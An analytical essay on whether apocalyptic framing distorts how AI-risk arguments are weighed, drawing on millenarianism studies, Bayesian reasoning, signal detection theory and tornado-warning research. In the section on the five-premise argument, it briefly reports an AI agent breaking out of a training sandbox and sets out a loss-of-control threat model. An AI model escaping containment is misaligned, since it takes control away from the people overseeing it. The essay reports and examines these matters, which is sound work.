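# Whether apocalyptic framing changes how arguments about AI risk are weighed

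## Apocalyptic arguments and the case for AI risk

To make an apocalyptic argument is to claim that the world as people know it will end soon and abruptly, and that nothing will be the same afterwards. The best-known examples are religious. Bleich and Star, writing in The Conversation (2024), trace the word to the Greek *apokalypsis*, an uncovering, which New Testament authors used for the revelation of God's plan for the world. Journalists now also write of a nuclear, climate or AI apocalypse. Bleich and Star searched three leading American newspapers for articles from 1980 to 2023 that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". Excluding those centred on religion or entertainment, they found 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI hardly appeared in these articles until 2015, but in 2023 it came up more often than nuclear war for the first time.

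Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies argue that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently remove human control. This AI risk argument resembles a prophecy of the end of the world, but its proponents cite human and natural causes rather than God, so it counts as a secular apocalyptic argument. Its apocalyptic form may lead listeners to accept it more or less readily than its reasons warrant. Testing whether this happens is difficult because the form and the reasons are hard to separate fully.

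### Cohn's five marks, with and without the miracle

Millenarian belief is the belief that the present world will soon end and that a wholly different one will replace it. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Scholars have since stretched it in so many directions that any exact definition has to be partly a matter of choice, as Svenungsson points out in *Millenarianism*, an encyclopedia article on the theology. A convenient choice is that of the historian Norman Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, who studied sects among the rootless poor of medieval Europe. Millenarian movements, on Cohn's account, always picture salvation as:

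- collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- earthly: it happens in this world and not in a heaven elsewhere;
- imminent: it comes "both soon and suddenly";
- total: it transforms life on earth completely, into perfection and not mere improvement;
- miraculous: supernatural agents bring it about, or help to.

Without supernatural agents, the miraculous mark is lost by definition. The earthly mark still applies, but it no longer distinguishes anything, because all secular events happen in this world. The collective mark changes its meaning. The believers Cohn described expected to be saved while others were damned, whereas the AI risk argument has no elect, because if people lose control of AI, the engineers who warned about it lose control along with everyone else.

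Totality still applies to the AI case, although Cohn's movements looked forward to perfection and an AI catastrophe would be the reverse. Yonina Talmon, in the encyclopedia article *Millenarism*, observed that most such movements expect a catastrophe followed by a redemption, but some expect only one of the two. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a critical dictionary of apocalyptic movements, reflects a looser modern usage that covers both the hope that technology will bring a golden age and the fear that it will destroy the human race. So technological optimists can make an argument of the same form as the pessimists. Talmon's definition also includes "ultimate" as a separate term, meaning that there is no way back. Irreversibility matters a good deal in the AI case, and it belongs with totality here.

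The imminent mark survives whole, but Cohn packed two claims into it. An event can be near without being abrupt, as retirement is, and abrupt without being near, as a distant earthquake might be. Splitting "soon" from "suddenly" and adding "total" gives three features:

- *Imminence* is the claim that the event is near, often with a date.
- *Discontinuity* is the claim that the event breaks with past trends, so that ordinary experience is a poor guide to it. This is somewhat wider than Cohn's "suddenly", because a break with the past need not happen overnight.
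- *Total transformation* is the claim that the event changes everything for everyone, for the worst or the best.

Having these features tells nobody where an argument came from. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, accuses many scholars of a simple fallacy: religious apocalypses contain images of catastrophe, a secular text contains images of catastrophe, therefore religion influenced the text. A wet driveway may mean rain, Jones remarks, or it may mean a sprinkler. Writers can get their pictures of ruin from histories of war. Jones also complains that critics use "apocalyptic" as a weapon, to taint an ideology by association with beliefs that most people find bizarre. The word describes a form here, and somebody who applies it to the AI risk argument has not yet given a reason to doubt it. (Whether belief in AI risk resembles a religion in other ways is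 a separate dispute.)

Talmon noted that all millenarian movements are vague about how the new order will arrive; believers expect God to bring it about somehow. A speaker who predicts such a change without invoking God has to name its causes, and other people can then ask whether those causes exist and would have the predicted effect.

### The argument in five premises

The causes in the AI risk argument fit into five premises:

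1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that are better than people at most intellectual work.
2. They may succeed within years.
3. Present methods do not reliably give such systems the aims that their developers intend.
4. Competition favours deploying the systems anyway.
5. People might then lose control and not regain it.

None of the five involves malice or consciousness. The conclusion is that permanent loss of human control is a real possibility, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

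Few dispute that companies are trying to build smarter AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the company's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*. They also look ahead to "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people.

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) would arrive within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might be developed. Members of the same group have since published a more precise forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027,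 barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast's precise-looking range depends on a rather imprecise estimate.

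Lifland and colleagues write flatly that companies are not on track to align an AI of this kind, meaning to give it the intended aims. The companies' conduct lends this some support. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for training. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment. Developers who act like this do not fully trust their methods, but their caution does not establish how those methods would work in the systems the premise concerns, which are more capable than any that exist.

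The two delays are also mixed evidence about competition. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, a September news report by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), took its title from a similar, earlier plea. Yet both companies did hold back, so the premise should be read to mean only that competition favours deployment, not that it compels it.

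Loss of control has the least evidence, because nobody has seen it happen on this scale. Altman and Brockman argue on general grounds that it is possible. Faisal (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, giving AI the right aims would not be enough to remove the danger. A sceptic can reply that people will see this coming and stop short. OpenAI proposes roughly that, with limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and proof of safeguards before each further step. Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

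### One argument in two wordings

The following two texts contain these five premises, with the same evidence and the same probabilities. The first has a ticking clock, a rupture and an all-or-nothing ending:

> Companies are racing to build machines that outperform humans at most intellectual work, and one forecasting team gives them a 35–65% chance of success before 2028. Success would be a turning point in history, because something would outthink humans for the first time. No existing method reliably gives such machines the aims we intend, yet competition favours releasing them anyway. Once they are released, there is a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control.

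The second is plain:

Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. One forecasting team puts the companies' chance of success before 2028 at 35–65%. Such systems would be the first things ever to outperform people at this work. Current methods do not reliably give them the intended aims, but competition gives companies a reason to deploy them anyway. If they were deployed, there would be a 10% chance that people permanently lose control.

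The range of 35–65% comes from Lifland and colleagues, who were forecasting a harder achievement than "most intellectual work", so if anything it is too low here. The 10% is a placeholder, not anyone's estimate. If we assume for simplicity that companies are certain to deploy whatever they succeed in building, the chance that they succeed before 2028 and people then permanently lose control is between 0.35 × 0.10 and 0.65 × 0.10, or 3.5% to 6.5%. A reader of either text can do this sum and get the same result.

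The two texts share the same *content*, meaning the premises, the evidence for them and the inference drawn from them. They differ in *framing*, the choices of wording, imagery, order and emphasis that can vary while the content stays the same. A rough test for telling content from framing is to change a phrase and see whether the change affects what would make the argument wrong. Nobody could refute "the clock is ticking", but if companies have built nothing of the kind by January 2028, that is some evidence against a forecast that gave success before 2028 a 65% chance.

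The test also shows the main difficulty: imminence, discontinuity and total transformation are partly claims about the world, so an editor cannot remove them without changing the argument. The plain version still includes a date, and replacing "before 2028" with "eventually" would produce a different argument, one that leaves decades to prepare. The plain version also still describes something without precedent that ends in an irreversible loss, which separates this case from an ordinary industrial accident. A text that left these claims out would be calmer, but it would be misleading if they are true.

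Some phrases in the dramatic text might lead a literal-minded reader to believe things for which nobody has argued. "History breaks in two" suggests that the change will be quick, but systems could overtake people at one kind of work after another over several years. "All or nothing" suggests that the other 90% is a good outcome, which the premises don't establish either. Plain wording also frames the argument, because "lose control and do not regain it" sounds so routine that a reader could miss that it refers to everybody's future. If two groups of readers reacted differently to these texts, the difference alone would not show which group was right.

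Real documents mix apocalyptic framing with argument. Lifland and colleagues open by saying they want to publish quickly "given the urgency of the topic", and they call a pause in AI development "incredibly urgent". They also give their probabilities, set out several forecasting methods with differing results, and ask readers to correct their mistakes. Their urgency is partly tone, but it also follows from their forecast, because if the forecast is right, there is little time left to act.

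### Believing too readily and dismissing too readily

Dramatic framing can make a reader too fearful or too hopeful. Someone who reads the dramatic version might conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not. The text doesn't support this, because the stated figures would put the total at no more than 10% even if success were certain at some later date. This reader has treated the deadline and the drama as further evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote Altman on the "glorious future" that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and a reader who believes in that future because it sounds near and complete makes the same mistake.

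Some readers may dismiss an argument about AI risk as soon as they recognise it as apocalyptic. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens with a list that could prompt this reaction: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to end civilisation, and today many people fear AI. Such failed predictions may be a good reason for doubt, once someone has worked out which of them are comparable to the AI case. But a reader who puts the probability at zero because earlier prophets were wrong has rejected the argument without finding a false premise in it. The essay *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* connects millennial thinking with both underestimates and overestimates of catastrophic risk.

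## When the form of an argument is evidence and when it is a bias

Readers can reasonably let the form of an argument affect how much they believe it. If false warnings are dramatic more often than true ones, drama is a reason for some doubt, just as spelling mistakes are a reason to doubt a letter that seems to come from a bank. Form biases readers only when it changes their belief too much, too little or in the wrong direction. Identifying a bias therefore requires a way to work out how much the form should change their belief.

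### What the form is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

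The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one sweeping warning in fifty is true, so the prior odds are 1:49, and that 60% of false warnings and 30% of true ones have apocalyptic form. The likelihood ratio of the form is then 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so a listener who notices the form should halve the odds to 1:98, a probability of about 1%. The listener then finds evidence in the content that is 20 times as probable if the warning is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 20:98, or about 17%. Without the discount for form, the odds would have been 20:49, or about 29%.

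The discount matters, but the content matters much more. Dismissing a warning on its form alone would require a far more extreme ratio. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, compared the case for AI risk to a religious claim that a god is coming, and gave arguments of this form almost no weight, mostly because earlier claims like it had failed. For form alone to lower the probability from 29% to 1%, the ratio would have to be about 1/40. If 60% of false warnings were apocalyptic, only 1.5% of true ones could be. That is hard to believe, because someone who correctly foresees a sudden and total change can hardly describe it without sounding apocalyptic.

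Briggs could answer that the low prior justifies doubt, because far fewer than one in fifty of these warnings come true. That may be right, but a listener who takes the prior from the record of apocalyptic warnings has already counted the apocalyptic form once, in choosing that record, and should not halve the odds for it again.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay about existential risk, defends a milder discount. Its author is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones and that this should make them somewhat less credible, but does not know how much less. A group can escape the discount by clearly distinguishing its prediction from the failed ones and showing why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists meet these conditions, partly because all 17 of the older climate models in one assessment correctly projected warming.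 AI researchers do not, in the author's view, because they have no such record. Even if that verdict is wrong, a group can meet the conditions only by producing evidence, so the apocalyptic form of a prediction puts the burden of proof on the people making it.

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy gives a reason to expect the ratio to be below 1. People are fascinated by stories of the apocalypse, so they may find such stories more attractive than they should when somebody presents them as fact. If so, false warnings of this kind will circulate more widely than their evidence deserves. Levy thinks this justifies some discount, but he also distinguishes enjoying a prediction from believing it. In a 2012 Ipsos poll, one person in seven around the world reported believing that the end was near, yet few seem to have worried about it. Climate scientists, by contrast,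 act as though they believe their forecasts, and well-funded critics scrutinize their evidence. Levy concludes that the fascination has little to do with why climate scientists expect catastrophe, and that it is probably too soon to judge the experts who fear AI. The hostile scrutiny is the better of his two signs, because sincere people can be wrong, as some followers of every failed prophet have been.

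The ratio could also be above 1 for particular speakers. If an engineer who has written dull reports for twenty years writes an alarming one, the alarm is probably informative. Anyone who applies the discount to warnings of ruin should also work out how much to discount promises of a golden age.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 17% in the example may be wrong even if all the other figures are right, because multiplying the two ratios assumes that form and content are separate pieces of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the problem with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that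 it is night should not change that answer. The night matters only because of the sprinkler, so in probability theory the sprinkler is said to *screen off* the night.

Yudkowsky applied this to experts. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's belief is evidence of an argument that the listener has not heard. Once the listener knows the argument fully, the expert's belief adds very little:

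P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

Form could work in the same way. Suppose false warnings are more dramatic than true ones only because people with poor evidence make up for it with drama. Take 10,000 warnings with the invented figures from before, so that 200 are true and 9,800 are false. All the true ones have good evidence, and so do 490 of the false ones, which gives the content its ratio of 20. Among warnings with good evidence, 30% of both the true and the false ones are apocalyptic. That makes 60 true and 147 false apocalyptic warnings, so 29% of them are true. The plain warnings with good evidence include 140 true and 343 false ones, so 29% of those are true as well. A listener who has checked the evidence therefore learns nothing more from the form. The other 5,733 false apocalyptic warnings all have poor evidence, so checking the evidence has already excluded them.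 Halving the odds as well would penalize a warning with good evidence for the poor evidence behind others.

If the apocalyptic share of the 490 false warnings with good evidence were 60% instead of 30%, 294 of them would be apocalyptic. Adding the 60 true ones gives 354 apocalyptic warnings with good evidence, of which 17% are true. The discount would then be correct even after the listener has examined the content. The disagreement is therefore about whether false warnings are still more often apocalyptic than true ones when their evidence looks equally good.

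The form of an argument might be evidence about whether it is right, since a listener seldom sees everything that bears on the question. Yudkowsky lists several reasons why an expert's opinion never becomes quite worthless, and they apply to form too. A listener who cannot follow a technical argument hears only "impressive noises". Even one who can follow it may not know what counterevidence the speaker has left out, and some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire. One such step is the premise that present methods do not reliably give AI systems the intended aims, which few readers could test for themselves. A listener cannot tell from the speech alone that an objection is missing, but a habit of invoking imminent deadlines may be a sign of a speaker who would omit one. Form is therefore some evidence for a person who has heard only one side, and it should count for less as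 that person reads the replies.

### Arguments that a listener cannot assess

Some people read the replies to an argument and still cannot tell who is right. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander described reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed to him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he could not believe he had been taken in, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he decided to believe the professors.

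Alexander defends this in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his prior. He still trusts his own reason on most subjects, but he thinks that the average uneducated person does not and should not. Such people protect themselves by refusing to be talked into anything that sounds weird, because otherwise any swindler could persuade them. The AI risk argument is abstract and sounds weird, and some of its proponents have spent years refining it, so a listener who cannot find a flaw in it still has some reason not to change their mind.

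But a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, so Alexander goes further than his own rule allows when he writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a new theory of the Bronze Age was right. A listener who began at odds of 1:49 still sees a 2% chance of permanently losing human control, which is not negligible.

The ratio is also unlikely to be exactly 1. If true arguments convince a listener 60% of the time and false ones 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.2. Being convinced then raises the odds only from 1:49 to 1.2:49, a probability of about 2.4%. Five such arguments would raise the probability to about 5% if they were independent, but arguments for AI risk usually share premises, so five of them are often not much stronger evidence than one.

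It is less clear what a listener who cannot judge the arguments should rely on. Alexander had a settled profession to trust. With AI, some of the people who know the technology best are giving the warning and others reject it, so trusting the experts does not settle the question. Alexander describes a small version of this problem in a later essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*. He wanted to know whether a premenstrual disorder was specific to certain cultures, and found that an article in Slate said it was while one in Vox said it was not. Each cited about five studies and accused the other side's view of being rooted in sexism, so all he could do was compare the studies.

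The same essay describes what happens to people when others dismiss their arguments by type. As a teenager Alexander believed in Atlantis, partly because he had gone diving and seen what looked like underwater pyramids. The sceptics he read told him that only a stupid or racist person would believe this. They were right about Atlantis, but none of them explained how natural processes can make rocks look artificial, and it took him about five years to give up the belief. Alexander had already conceded in the earlier essay that only people without this learned helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong, so it is sensible for one person to refuse to listen as long as somebody else is checking the arguments.

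The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further than Alexander in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that a person can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw, since the best explanation may be that someone clever has built a misleading argument. This defence requires knowing that the conclusion is false, so it is not available to a sceptic who merely thinks it unlikely that people will lose control of AI.

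Alexander's solution is probably the most useful part of his story. A reader can apply it by reading the most persuasive case that AI will ruin everything and the most persuasive case that it will bring a golden age. A reader who is convinced by each in turn has learned that feeling convinced is weak evidence that an argument is right.

### Where a belief came from

People also discount an argument by guessing where it came from. They reason that because it sounds like a prophecy, its supporters must have got it from religion or an appetite for doom, and that it is therefore false. Logic textbooks call this the *genetic fallacy*, which means judging a belief by its origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the APA. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry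 pointed this out when other countries considered similar bans. The origin is irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

Boudry thinks that origins often do matter. At a séance with a Ouija board, a cup slides around and spells out words, although everyone at the table denies pushing it. Psychologists have found that the participants move it themselves, with tiny muscle movements they are unaware of. This does not prove that no ghost was there, but the moving cup was the only evidence for one, and it now has another explanation.

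In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) points out an asymmetry in what a belief's origin can show. If a belief came from a reliable process, such as seeing a cat at close range in daylight, that is good evidence that it is true, but if it came from an unreliable process, that is not evidence that it is false. For example, a magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the process is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths, and such processes are rare.

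An eight-ball's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a friend is sure of something only because an eight-ball told him so, his certainty isn't evidence, and a listener who learns this should return to the prior. That feels like a refutation when the claim is about ghosts, because the prior is tiny, but the size of the prior for loss of control over AI is part of the dispute. One of Klement's few examples of an anti-reliable source is an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction about somebody's life. Detailed predictions are mostly false unless something ties them to the facts. This would also be true of a prophecy that named the day and manner of the end, but it applies much less to the claim that permanent loss of control is a real possibility.

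A speaker's identity can matter when listeners take a premise on trust, as Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains, but it has no bearing on whether the premises support the conclusion. OpenAI's leaders say that pausing work on their most capable models put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Readers who have only their word for this have reason to consider that they run the company. But readers don't need to know who assembled the five premises of the AI risk argument to judge whether, together, they make loss of control a real possibility.

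The origin of an idea stops mattering once there is enough evidence for it. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but Yudkowsky remarks in *The Genetic Fallacy* that it would make no difference now if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist, because experiments have confirmed it. The AI risk argument has some evidence behind it, but less than the benzene ring has, so its origins deserve a little attention. Yudkowsky advises particular suspicion of attacks on a belief's origins when one already dislikes the belief. Every side in this dispute can make such attacks. Pessimists may be drawn to apocalyptic stories, optimists may be engaged in wishful thinking or have a financial stake, and sceptics may prefer not to worry. Even if all of this were true, it would not settle who is right about AI. Critics who trace the pessimists' view to religion would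 also need to show that it developed from religion, because, as Jones argued about secular apocalyptic texts in general, resemblance does not show descent.

### A strict listener and a confused one

To find out how listeners actually respond to the form of an argument, rather than how they should, researchers have to separate two easily confused effects. Apocalyptic wording might make people demand more before they accept any argument, strong or weak, which is a change of *threshold*. Or it might make them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which is a loss of *discrimination*.

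Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studying perception, has a measure for each. It assumes that every argument gives the listener some impression of strength, that strong arguments give a higher impression on average, and that the listener accepts whatever lies above a cut-off. Accepting a strong argument is a *hit* and accepting a weak one is a *false alarm*. Then:

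- discrimination: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- threshold: c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. A higher d′ means the listener discriminates better, and c is positive for a strict listener and negative for a lenient one.

Suppose that people accept 70% of strong arguments and 30% of weak ones when the wording is plain. The table compares this with two ways they might respond to apocalyptic wording. The acceptance rates are again invented, and the average assumes equal numbers of strong and weak arguments.

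| Response | Strong accepted | Weak accepted | d′ | c | Average accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 50% |
| Apocalyptic wording, stricter listeners | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 32.5% |
| Apocalyptic wording, confused listeners | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |

The stricter listeners accept far fewer arguments, but they tell strong ones from weak ones as well as before. The confused listeners have lost most of that ability, though they accept exactly as many arguments as before. A researcher who looked only at the average acceptance rate would see a large effect in the first group and none in the second.

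Unlike confusion, strictness may not be a fault. If accepting a weak argument is as bad as rejecting a strong one, a threshold of 0.52 is the best choice for someone who thinks apocalyptic wording divides the odds that an argument is strong by about 1.7. Listeners with this threshold are slightly too lenient if the true figure is 2, and too strict if the wording is unrelated to strength. An experiment that presents every argument in both wordings removes any such relation, so being stricter about one wording is an error there, though it could still be a good habit outside the laboratory.

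Psychologists have already had this dispute over a related effect, *belief bias*. Many people accept this argument as valid: all flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known experiment from 1983. People accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but 46% of valid and 8% of invalid ones when it was unbelievable. For decades, most theorists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they do not believe.

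Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which a total of 993 participants also rated their confidence. They found that the believability of a conclusion did not generally change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. However, an earlier study by Trippas's group, summarised in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, found that believability did affect accuracy among more able reasoners, with complex arguments, and when people had unlimited time.

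If the general finding carried over to AI risk, people who find the conclusion unbelievable would reject both good and bad arguments for it more often, without getting worse at telling them apart. It may well not carry over, because the syllogisms were either valid or invalid, whereas arguments about AI are better or worse by degrees, and a believable conclusion is not the same as calm wording. Trippas and colleagues also warn against reading too much into c. The data cannot show whether people held believable arguments to a lower standard or whether all such arguments, valid and invalid, seemed stronger to them. Similarly, a higher c for apocalyptic wording could mean that listeners had raised their standards or that the wording made every argument sound worse.

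Research on misinformation shows how averages can mislead. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of people who spread false stories by using them. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, which the researchers took as a sign that the game worked. But players who had only become more suspicious of everything would also give false headlines lower ratings. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports a reanalysis of the earlier data that measured discrimination and response bias separately. In all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false. Such a player might come to doubt both the false claim that 5G masts cause COVID-19 and the true claim that vaccines protect against it.

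One of the two exceptions came from a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discrimination clearly improved. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly.

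Seabrooke and colleagues point out that even comparing the average rating for true headlines with the average for false ones does not fully separate discrimination from response bias. With AI risk, a single average is even harder to interpret. If readers of an apocalyptic version of an argument put the danger at 17% and readers of a plain version put it at 29%, we could not tell from the averages whether the first group correctly allowed for the argument's form or counted the same evidence twice.

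## Imminent deadlines, false alarms and dates that move

People tend to take a threat more seriously when it feels close. But a near date also means they can soon check the warning, and if nothing happens by then, they may not listen to the next one. Both effects matter for AI, because one forecasting team has moved its dates later and then earlier again in less than two years.

### How a near date changes the way a threat feels

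*Psychological distance* is psychologists' term for how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is far in the future, will happen elsewhere or to other people, or seems unlikely. People generally think about remote events in abstract terms and about close ones in concrete detail. A disaster predicted for "some time this century" feels remote. If it is predicted for 2027, most listeners can picture it interrupting a life they recognise, because they already know roughly where they will be living and how old their children will be.

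A near date can also make a threat look smaller, because a short period usually contains less risk than a long one. A 10% chance of disaster over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, describe *compounding bias*, a tendency to focus on the low probability of a disaster in the immediate future rather than the high probability over a longer period. So a speaker who says "1% this year" may worry people less than one who says "10% this decade", even if they mean the same risk.

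Climate campaigners have already tried using a deadline. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned this range of 12 to 34 years into a deadline of 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues trace how the climate deadline came about. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and later expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak temperature rises almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, so they could convert the limit into a carbon budget. Dividing the remaining budget by current annual emissions gave a number of years,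 and research institutes in Canada and Germany put countdown clocks on their websites. Nothing in particular happens when the clock reaches zero, though the arithmetic is sound enough. Asayama and colleagues call the deadline an illusory cliff edge, because the effects of climate change are more likely to be intermittent and gradual.

Asayama and colleagues accept that the climate deadline had an effect. Degrees and tonnes of carbon convey little urgency to non-experts, whereas everyone has experience of running out of time, and the youth climate movement grew after the headlines. But they worry that people who are short of time will concentrate on the deadline and neglect whatever seems less pressing, such as whether a policy is fair. They also worry that governments will be too ready to postpone the deadline, either by letting temperatures overshoot the limit for a while or by using solar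 geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), which wouldn't cut emissions. They expect alarm to persuade mainly people who are already concerned, and to make others cynical when the predicted disaster doesn't come.

All of this is plausible, but the article is a commentary. It draws on research about scarcity in general and doesn't measure how people reacted to "12 years". To test that, researchers would have to give similar groups the same warning with and without a date, and measure discrimination as well as concern. Mike Hulme, who co-wrote the article, has also argued in an interview with Grist that campaigners should stop chasing deadlines, because people care about how climate change affects their lives, not about thermometer readings. In effect, Hulme would reduce the psychological distance by talking about people and places instead of dates.

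In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level. The three years ran out in June 2020, as Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that week. The essay had set a deadline for action, not predicted a disaster for 2020, so the fact that the weather was much the same afterwards was not evidence about whether the essay was right.

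Warnings about AI contain both predicted dates and deadlines for action. Lifland and colleagues say that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, which anyone can check at the end of that year. They also call for a pause now, which sets a deadline. If no one pauses and life goes on as usual for some months, that is hardly evidence against them.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

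The *false alarm effect*, or cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones have proved false. Researchers have studied it with American tornado warnings, which name a place and a time, so anyone can check whether they were right. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false alarm ratio, is the usual measure of how often warnings fail.

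In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a severe storm about what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures do not show. In their model, each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio multiplied the odds of taking protective action by about 0.98, so a county with a ratio ten points higher would have odds about 18% lower. The odds of taking shelter would be about 39% lower.

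This result is hard to explain, because people seem not to have noticed the failures that supposedly cost warnings their trust. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a scale of ten, although most warnings in most areas were false. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Residents may react to experiences that they don't think of as false alarms, or the counties may differ in some way that the model left out. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge considerable caution about the result.

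Lim and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect. They surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016, about 30% of whom lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. Trainor and colleagues review older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, most of which found no cry-wolf effect either.

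So false alarms probably do some damage, but people don't generally stop responding altogether like the villagers in the fable, and it would be foolish to. If one tornado warning in four is right and sheltering means half an hour in the basement, it makes sense to go down every time. Slowing AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, so listeners could reasonably lose patience sooner. They also have less evidence to go on, since tornado warnings sometimes come true but a large-scale loss of control over AI has no precedent.

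The effect of a failed warning may depend on how it fails. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described one issued without good cause. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source.

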